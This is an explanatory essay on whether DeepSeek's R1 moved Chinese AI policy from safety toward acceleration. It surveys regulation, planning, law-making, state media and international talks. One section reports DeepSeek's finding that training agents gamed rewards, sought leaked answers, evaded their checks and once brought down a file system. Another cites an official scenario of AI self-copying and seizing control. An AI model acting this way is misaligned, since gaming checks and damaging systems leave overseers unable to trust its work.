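# Did DeepSeek's success push Chinese AI policy from safety toward acceleration?

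## DeepSeek and Chinese AI policy before 2025

The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in 2023. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems and that anyone could download. One view is that this success pushed Chinese AI policy from safety toward acceleration, meaning faster development and wider use ahead of precaution, because the government saw that Chinese companies could compete and backed rapid deployment and open release. Another is that official concern about dangerous AI continued after R1 and in some respects grew. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, offer a third view, that new confidence in Chinese technology inclines the government toward control while a weak economy pushes it toward growth.

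### Anquan, and who makes policy

Part of the disagreement comes from the Chinese word anquan (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". In an official text it can cover an industrial accident, a data leak, a politically unwelcome chatbot answer, foreign espionage or an AI system that escapes human control. Translators have to pick one English word, and their choice changes what the policy seems to be about. For example, the technical requirements for generative AI that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 list 31 anquan risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. How often leaders mention anquan is therefore very weak evidence of whether they worry about catastrophic accidents.

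Chinese policy is supposed to give equal weight to development and security, a principle stated in Article 3 of the country's 2023 rules on generative AI. Agencies can cite this principle to justify either faster deployment or new safety tests, so its use is weak evidence of a policy shift. Some readings favor development, such as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan's analysis of the 2023 rules, titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" in the Carnegie Endowment's translation. If falling behind is itself a security risk, the principle no longer limits acceleration. Better evidence of a shift would be a change in what developers must do, which requirements they can skip, and where officials put money and deadlines.

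Several bodies can make such changes. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, sets the political direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into national plans and assigns the work to ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI. The standards committee TC260 writes the technical details under the CAC's guidance. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports of goods and technologies.

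### The baseline: 2023 and 2024

Chinese policy had already moved toward development before DeepSeek became widely known. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. The draft would have made developers responsible for the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, a standard that Carnegie Endowment analysts call effectively impossible to meet. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, and large companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

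The final version of July 2023 adopted many of these suggestions. It required developers to take effective measures to improve their data, whereas the April draft would have required them to guarantee its quality. It also exempted models that a company does not offer to the public in China and added the equal-weight formula. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Signature order is a fair guide to influence in the Chinese system. Plans for a comprehensive AI law were delayed. The rules stayed burdensome by American standards, but more companies got through them, filing 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

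Over the same period, Chinese officials spoke more often about extreme risks, which they had rarely mentioned before. Until about 2023, "AI safety" in China had mostly meant control of content. Chinese representatives then attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and senior academics with government ties began to write about catastrophic risks such as the loss of human control. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social direction for about five years, called for an AI safety supervision and regulation system. The call appears beside cybersecurity in the resolution's passage on public safety, so it is unclear how much of it concerned frontier AI risk, the danger of very large harm from the most capable models. The Carnegie Endowment analysts note that for months afterward there was no clear sign of a government-connected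 safety institute.

TC260 was more explicit in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. The framework divides risks into those from the technology itself and those from its use. The second group includes a scenario in which a future system acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. Few government-backed documents anywhere had described this risk so bluntly. But the framework was not binding, and no company had to test a model for any of these behaviours before releasing it.

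By late 2024, China had softened its main AI rules to help companies catch up, and its guidance mentioned loss of control of AI but attached no duties to it. R1 therefore could not have pushed policy away from putting safety first, because China did not have such a policy. If the loosening of rules or the attention to loss of control increased after January 2025, the increase might have been due to DeepSeek or might have continued an earlier trend.

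### R1 and its reception

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced this kind of model with o1 in September 2024. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) judged R1 roughly on par with o1 and noted that DeepSeek had a first version working only a couple of months after o1's release. Earlier Chinese efforts had taken far longer to catch up.

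DeepSeek trained R1 using reinforcement learning. It gave the model problems, rewarded correct answers and let it develop its own reasoning steps, relying less on worked examples from people. According to Nature Asia's summary, R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark and did well on competitive programming and graduate-level science, but it sometimes mixed languages within an answer and improved little on software engineering.

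The training cost drew as much attention as the scores. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model for under $6 million on about 2,000 chips, while Meta had used more than 16,000 for its latest system. Winter-Levy cautioned at the time that the figure almost certainly left out data centres, the purchase of the chips and the salaries of a large technical team. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* later reported that turning that base model into R1 cost about $300,000 more. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, for free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell what they download, and a release like this cannot be withdrawn.

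Investors sold American technology stocks heavily because they thought leading AI might need fewer chips and earn smaller margins than they had assumed. Some of President Trump's advisers spoke of a "Sputnik moment". The release also raised questions in Washington about the export controls that had restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Sheehan and Winter-Levy thought the controls still mattered, because DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while the sales were legal and Liang named computing power as the company's main obstacle.

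Beijing seems to have been surprised too, though the evidence is indirect. Chinese leaders had spent two years treating their AI industry as a laggard in need of help, and the company that closed the gap was a small offshoot of a hedge fund, without the standing of Alibaba or Baidu. Carnegie Endowment analysts tentatively infer surprise from the confidence that followed. Officials had noticed the company before the global uproar, since Liang was a guest at a symposium that Premier Li Qiang held on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. On 17 February he was among the entrepreneurs whom Xi Jinping received in Beijing. The Chinese technology press, for instance 雷峰网's *梁文锋狙击战*, tends to present the official attention as a consequence of R1, which fits the second meeting much better than the first.

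The attention also led to restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment analysts cite reports from early 2025 that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Leading AI researchers outside DeepSeek were also told to avoid travelling to the United States. Sheehan had anticipated something like this in January, when he called the government's new confidence a "double-edged sword" for the industry.

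These measures are anquan in the sense of guarding a national asset. They keep people and know-how in the country but do nothing to make a model less dangerous, so they count as neither safety policy nor acceleration policy. They also did not permanently block outside investment in the company. DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first financing round, which closed in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2026).

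### What Liang and DeepSeek have said

Liang's public statements are few and unusually consistent. In May 2023 the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves asked him why a quantitative trading fund would build large language models. In the translation of that interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he answered that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, was probably among the hardest things the team could attempt next. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) identifies AGI as his ultimate goal in both of his long interviews. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile, quotes him calling open source "a cultural practice, rather than a business practice" that brings a company soft power.

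A much longer statement leaked in July 2026, in the record of an almost four-hour meeting that Liang held with investors that May. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which printed the text, warned that software had transcribed and tidied it without separating the speakers, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Bloomberg had not verified it either. But 李 and 温's *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026), written for China's National Business Daily, reported that an institution that invested in DeepSeek had confirmed the record's authenticity. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that Liang suspended further fundraising partly out of frustration at the reports. The substance is probably his, though individual phrases and figures may be wrong.

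In the record, Liang describes progress toward AGI as a staircase. Liang assigns chain-of-thought reasoning to 2025 and agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, to 2026. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its initial training. Liang then expects a "singularity", a model that can do everything people can do, including doing research and building its own successor. Robots are the last step. Liang says a lack of computing power is holding the company back, and does not name regulation as an obstacle.

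Liang told the investors that openness is "our original intention", and contrasted DeepSeek with its rival Zhipu, which he thinks opens its models under pressure. DeepSeek's strongest models will also be open, since he sees no benefit in closing them, according to the digest in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The commercial argument is that DeepSeek prices its service so that a batch of hardware pays for itself in ten months, and Liang reckons nobody else who downloads the weights can run them cheaply enough to undercut it. When the company opened its DeepInfer software in October 2026, a research engineer similarly said that the opponent in AI was time, not other developers, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026).

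DeepSeek has published some work on safety. It signed the voluntary commitments that Chinese AI companies made in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a peer-reviewed account of R1 published in Nature in September 2025, includes a statement on ethics and safety. It acknowledges that hostile prompts can get R1 to produce dangerous content, that better reasoning makes such content more practical to act on, and that outsiders can remove the protections from an open model by training it further. It rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and higher once DeepSeek's own filtering system checks the answers. People who run their own copy have to supply their own filter. The assessment appeared eight months after the weights did, too late to affect the release.

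The 2026 work concerns reward hacking, in which a model collects its training reward without doing the task as intended. DeepSeek trains its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. A single unit of its system serves about three million sandboxes a day. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents frequently attempt reward hacking during training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), with Liang as the last-named author, describes agents that looked for leaked answers, tried to get around the checks on their work and, in one case, brought down a file system in the attempt. The team tightened limits on the files, internal channels and network addresses that an agent can reach. Huang and colleagues write that these controls "address only part of the problem" and offer no general defence against destructive behaviour.

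This is real safety engineering, and few companies publish this much detail about their agents' misbehavior. Any developer would also need to do this work to train a capable agent, since a model that cheats on its training tasks learns the wrong thing and makes test results worthless. It is weak evidence of how DeepSeek would handle a model that was dangerous because it worked well.

DeepSeek has said almost nothing about the dangers of AGI. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that the subject never comes up in the leaked record of Liang's meeting with investors. A long discussion of catastrophic risk would be unusual at an investor meeting, but Liang was describing AI that builds its own successors and promising to release the strongest models openly. Neither the Nature paper nor the sandbox paper names a level of capability at which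 DeepSeek would stop training or withhold the weights.

Staffing may be part of the explanation. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. The estimate is informal, does not single out DeepSeek, and comes from organisers who were seeking support for their own safety project. They also report, based on conversations with employees, that project leads preferred to keep senior researchers on capabilities and widely regarded a slower development cycle as too costly.

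## The case that policy turned toward acceleration

Liang's ambitions for DeepSeek do not show what the government wants, so evidence that Beijing changed course has to come from what officials did after R1. The Carnegie Endowment analysts, whose overall position is mixed, accept part of this claim and credit R1 with speeding up the adoption of AI. Many American politicians and executives hold a stronger version, in which China is racing the United States to build the most powerful AI. Evidence for one version may not support the other, since a country can put chatbots in every hospital without trying to reach AGI first.

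### AI Plus

The plan that best supports the claim is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August, seven months after R1. It is a set of "opinions", instructions to officials that do not bind companies as a law would. Its purpose is to "reshape humanity's paradigms of production and living" by spreading AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants AI in crop breeding, factory design, teaching, medical diagnosis, elder care, government paperwork and public tendering. It also wants companies to develop companionship apps faster.

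The plan says the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society. The State Council does not explain whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices in use. It counts cars, phones, computers, household devices and wearables as smart devices, so ordinary phone upgrades might account for much of the total. The targets set a direction for officials, but it is hard to tell how much extra effort they require.

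The State Council addressed the opinions to every provincial government and ministry and told them to adapt the work to local conditions. It put the economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordination and gave the CAC no named role. It also promised measures that would make experiments cheaper and less risky to run, including more fiscal support, long-term capital and government purchasing. It called for better "fault tolerance" systems, which usually means that officials and companies should not suffer for an honest failure.

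The last of the 14 numbered items in the State Council document covers safety (anquan, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates as "security" in the item's heading). It lists opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias as risks. It calls for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, under an "inclusive and prudent approach with categorized and graded management", but sets no deadline for these systems and names no agency to build them. It does not mention loss of control or help with biological attacks.

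This contrast is the best argument for a turn toward acceleration, because Chinese officials work to targets and only adoption has them. But it is not decisive, because the plan is about adoption, and the CAC and TC260 write safety requirements in other documents. In the opinions, the State Council did not cancel any existing requirement, and it asked for improvements to the system of security assessments and filings that developers already had to go through.

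A bigger problem for the claim is that the slogan predates R1. Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI Plus" initiative in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024, ten months before R1. The Carnegie Endowment analysts trace it to the December 2024 Central Economic Work Conference, the party leadership's yearly meeting on the economy, but that was also before R1. They describe the initiative as a spin-off of Internet Plus, an earlier campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries. DeepSeek's success therefore cannot have given Beijing the idea of spreading AI through the whole economy.

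R1 may still have had a narrower effect on AI Plus, by making leaders more ambitious or by convincing them that Chinese models were good enough to build on. In mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment analysts still called AI Plus "a policy meme", a rallying cry with no plan of action and no division of duties among ministries. The targets and the coordinating agency appeared only in the August opinions. But Chinese campaigns often begin as a slogan and get a detailed plan later, so the timing fits either explanation, and the opinions do not mention DeepSeek.

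Later planning followed the same line. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, published in its newsletter AI Safety in China, the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI compared the March 2026 plan with earlier policy. It found that many of the plan's phrases matched the AI Plus opinions almost word for word, and it saw no sharp break from the direction of 2024 and 2025. It also judged that the plan covered both AI development and AI safety in more depth than the previous five-year plan had.

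### The rush to deploy DeepSeek

DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in the provinces. In early 2025, large state-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt its models, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysts. Doctors used DeepSeek to help with treatment plans, hotel groups used it for customer service, and officials used it in searches for missing people. Liaoning, a province in the industrial northeast, responded to AI Plus with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. The plan aims to combine Shenyang's heavy industry with Dalian's technology companies. But the 100 billion yuan is a target for the industry's size, and the analysts do not count how many offices or companies installed DeepSeek.

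Low cost explains much of the speed. No province could sensibly pay to train its own frontier model, but R1 was free to download, and a local government could build a specialised application on it for a fraction of the price. Officials had been under pressure to act on AI Plus since 2024, and R1's release in January 2025 gave them a cheap and patriotic way to do so. This is the most convincing explanation of how DeepSeek could have sped up deployment, and it does not require Beijing to have changed its mind.

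It is less clear how deep the change went. The Carnegie Endowment analysts attribute the wave of projects partly to provincial leaders who wanted to attract investment and look competent. The same kinds of organisations had rushed to buy AI applications after the national AI plan of 2017, for similar reasons. Offices that install chatbots to impress their superiors may make little use of them. Private investors did not join in this time. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Many of the local governments that took the lead were heavily in debt, and American export controls limited the supply of chips for running the models.

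### The delayed AI law

The government had been preparing a comprehensive AI law. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws. In May 2025 the draft disappeared from the plan, replaced by a promise of "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI" (translated by AI Safety in China, 2025). The research firm Trivium China concluded in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law had not moved up the list of priorities.

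Officials had signalled that a comprehensive AI law was not imminent. In March 2025 Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, promised more research on AI and other emerging fields. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) linked this caution to industry's calls for growth and to rivalry with the United States. Soon afterward Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature and dean of Tsinghua University's law school, told a forum in Beijing that a comprehensive law was not immediately urgent. Zhou was also reluctant to borrow the European Union's approach, which sorts AI systems by risk, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Those who see a turn toward acceleration can read this as the government postponing a burden on its companies just as they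 were catching up.

Zhang Linghan, who led a group of scholars that wrote its own proposal for an AI law, disagreed. In two newspaper essays that AI Safety in China summarised, Zhang argued that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. Legislators could add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, such as the road traffic law for assisted driving, and regulators could issue small, quick rules for particular problems. A comprehensive law would come last. Consistent with Zhang's argument, legislators did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The article requires the state to support innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, but gives developers no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

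Two other legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, defended the same order of work in a July 2026 interview, excerpted in China Daily as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argued that AI's risks differ so much between industries that a general law written early would be too vague, and that legislators could learn what to put in it from court cases and local pilots. They thought legislators should focus for now on removing barriers to AI development and filling legal gaps on data, intellectual property and liability. Their reasons for waiting are practical, though waiting clearly suits companies that want to grow.

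By then the official wording had changed again. The State Council's plan for 2026 called for the government to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI". According to Phoebe Zhang's *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean*, the authorities had never before described the planned legislation in such detail. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, together with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and noted that China still had no national AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes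 law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The law's delay is modest evidence for acceleration. Work on it had slowed before R1, and a lasting turn away from regulation would not have led to the stronger wording of 2026. The law might not restrain developers much, and could even speed up development. The 2026 plan covers protecting data, computing power and property rights as well as regulating them, and it was an economic planning official who promised the law in November.

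### State media and the call for a slowdown

Chinese state media gave the claim some support in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that proposed slowing the advance of the most capable models to gain time to manage their risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed it. The Global Times, a state-run tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial and said its true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, carried another Global Times attack on its website, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in which a Chinese expert called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless".

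A few days later, the Global Times extended the criticism to Amodei's opponents in Washington. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted only its competitors to. Qi added, citing Stanford's AI Index, that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7%. If Beijing shares the experts' view, it will treat proposals for restraint as attempts to protect an American lead, and Chinese companies will have little reason to slow down.

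But Amodei's essay proposed more than a slowdown. It also urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to act against Chinese companies accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the essay argued everyone, not only Americans, would be in serious danger if China took the lead. Chinese commentators would probably have attacked these parts whatever they thought of the rest. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society told the reporters that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

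Distrust of Anthropic had also been growing before the essay. In late August an article by Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, described American proposals for "control" of AI as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* also reported that Chinese officials feared someone might use Anthropic's Mythos model against their country, and wondered why the company refused to let China use it for normal purposes.

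The official reply was milder than the editorials. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to work together, but did not reject slower development as such. The Global Times editorial itself warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The episode is good evidence that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that comes with chip controls, but it does not show how Beijing would respond to an offer without them.

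### Sputnik and the race to AGI

The idea that China is racing to AGI comes in large part from American reactions to R1. In January 2025 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into spending far more on science and space. The comparison captured the surprise in Washington and Silicon Valley, but it is a poor guide to Chinese policy because a private company built R1, whereas the Soviet state built Sputnik.

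American politicians have since used the race mainly to argue about American policy. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Amodei used the rivalry to argue for chip controls. Each of these arguments could rest on the fear that Beijing might be sprinting toward AGI, without proof that it was.

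Some evidence suggests that Beijing wants frontier models. The State Council's AI Plus opinions support new model architectures, AI chips and very large computing clusters, and the 2026 five-year plan mentions AGI. But the opinions do not mention AGI, though they cover topics from agricultural drones to childcare. The five-year plan's reference is so brief and careful that AI Safety in China took it as a sign that Beijing was still focused on nearer-term applications. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued in the Financial Times in April 2025 that China "isn't trying to win the AI race".

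Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at Trivium China, came to a similar conclusion after a speech by Xi Jinping in July 2026. In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), she wrote that Beijing was "prioritizing AI's long-term development over a sprint race" to the most advanced model. On this reading, China wants developing countries to run on Chinese AI, wants to shape the international rules, and wants its own industries to get the most economic value from the technology. These goals would take about a decade to reach, and being a few months behind the best American model would matter little.

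Schaefer's best evidence is Beijing's hard line on imports of chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer. DeepSeek is short of computing power, so a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably let its companies buy every advanced chip they could get. Restricting imports gives Chinese chipmakers customers and reduces dependence on the United States, but it slows progress now. A government that expected a long race to AGI and unreliable American supplies might make the same choice. The chip policy is therefore evidence against a sprint to AGI, but not against a slower effort to reach it.

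## The case that safety concern continued or grew

A government that wants AI in hospitals, schools and public offices has its own reasons to want it to be safe. Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, China's top science and technology official, said at Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out, that without working brakes "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence." According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, Ding also called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected threat. Such statements continued over the following months, which suggests that R1 did not turn Beijing away from safety, although statements alone don't show what action accompanied them.

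### Concordia AI's evidence

Concordia AI has made the fullest case that concern grew, in its yearly *State of AI Safety in China* reports and in a TIME essay by its founder, Brian Tse. *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Tse, 2025) responds to Americans who argue that China ignores AI safety and that the United States therefore cannot risk focusing on it. Tse wrote that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, and that the number of technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year.

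The 3,500 removals, from a CAC notice of June 2025, are the least useful of these figures because a product can break the CAC's rules without being capable of catastrophic harm. The standards figure covers AI standards in general, so part of the increase may just reflect a growing industry. It does include some safety standards, such as the first three national standards on generative AI security, which AI Safety in China reported were published in final form on 25 April 2025.

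Safety papers are better evidence of concern about extreme risks, but they reflect researchers' views more than the government's. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a 2026 Concordia AI report that counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 were at universities. The article also cites the writer Nick Corvino, who thinks independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

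Concordia AI takes part in the work it reports on. It wrote a risk management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and it runs a safety forum and a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. It would probably benefit if foreigners saw China as a serious partner on safety. But it also publishes bad news. The post titles listed on its *AI Safety in China* include a May 2026 finding that safety against loss of control was stagnating and an August 2026 update in which its risk indices had risen severalfold.

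Tse also pointed to the National Emergency Response Plan, which the government revised in February 2025 for the first time in 20 years. The new version lists AI safety among the risks for officials to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days after the plan's release, Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting on public security that AI safety was part of national security. Both steps followed the Third Plenum's July 2024 call for AI safety supervision, so they are better evidence of continued concern than of new alarm after R1.

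### The April 2025 study session

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, where an expert usually lectures on one subject and Xi gives a speech. On 25 April 2025 the subject was AI, for the first time since 2018. According to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity. He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

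In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI said they thought the leadership was calling AI's risks "unprecedented" for the first time. They also noted that the session's summary had a whole paragraph on safety, while such summaries often have only a sentence or two. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment went further and saw signs of "imminent regulatory action".

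But that was only one paragraph, and Xi spent far more of the speech on advanced chips and software that China can make for itself, on AI in industry, and on computing power, data, public purchasing and talent. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted that the summary did not mention large language models or AGI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision. Wagner and Zhou conceded that Xi had named no specific danger, and judged that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing safety policy. Trivium China (2025) read the session differently, predicting a wave of central and local government support for AI.

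Politburo study sessions usually publicise decisions rather than produce them. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a background brief from the National University of Singapore, describes them as increasingly a venue for "policy signalling or political charade" under Xi. Some do lead to action, and ChinaTalk gives the example of a 2019 session on blockchain that the industry ministry quoted in its guidance two years later. ChinaTalk also notes that lecturers can need three months to prepare, so planning for the AI session may have begun in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. If so, DeepSeek's success may have prompted the meeting at which Xi gave his strongest warning about AI until then.

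The follow-up was slow. Guidelines for AI emergencies came out later in 2025 but barely mentioned frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The AI Plus opinions repeated Xi's call but set no deadline. Fifteen months after the session, Xi was still urging people to put such systems in place.

### From the Action Plan to Xi's Shanghai speech

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang launched a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, the plan contained detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how they would be carried out. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) but gave few details. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded that China's diplomacy increasingly focused on spreading AI worldwide, and that frontier safety came second to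 development at home and abroad.

WAICO launched in Shanghai a year later, and Xi spoke at the conference for the first time. His speech (*Full text*, 2026) made four main points, the first about openness and innovation and the second about risk. He said AI should be "always under human control" and called for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the idea in January 2026, but about future technologies in general.

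Xi's use of the phrase "loss of control" in a public speech to a world audience is the best single piece of evidence that concern grew. Arcesati was not sure what he meant. In Chinese policy, a "controllable" technology can be one that meets political requirements, is secure against hackers or is made in China. But "loss of control" is hard to read as a phrase about censorship.

In the speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also discussed safety but made no such practical commitments on it. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China treated WAICO as part of Beijing's effort to spread Chinese AI, but she also expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

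Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested that the tone changed because Chinese models had neared the frontier. While the models lagged, officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote. Now the risks look closer, and a country that wants to lead has to engage with other countries' worries. On this account, the success of companies like DeepSeek increased official attention to safety, contrary to the acceleration view. Lu left open whether officials would act on these concerns.

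### Talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI risks in May 2024, and Tse complained in 2025 that no second meeting had followed. Contact resumed in 2026. Concordia AI reported the launch of a new dialogue in May, and officials discussed AI again during trade talks in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said that the next round would be in November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the launch of the dialogue.

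The White House called its AI agreement with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name doesn't mean the agreement is about AGI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explained that President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and had proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement. The Chinese version of the agreement uses "AI" throughout.

Lee (2026) pointed out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump said before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Beijing gives up little by agreeing to talk, and doing so gives it the standing of an equal. The incident channel is somewhat stronger evidence of concern, since a government would have little use for one unless it thought AI could cause an international emergency.

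### CnAISDA and its scientists

Several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI and two think tanks under the industry ministry. The launch came three weeks after R1's release, too soon for R1 to have prompted it.

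*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that draws on dozens of interviews, gives the most detailed account. It traces CnAISDA to a small group of scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. The 2023 Bletchley summit made the subject respectable, and members of the group then built CnAISDA as a body through which China could join the international discussion.

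CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. It has no regulatory power and, unlike the British and American institutes, was not set up to test frontier models itself. Some of its members do run tests, for example on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. According to an article in AI Frontiers, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It uses Tsinghua University's address and phone number.

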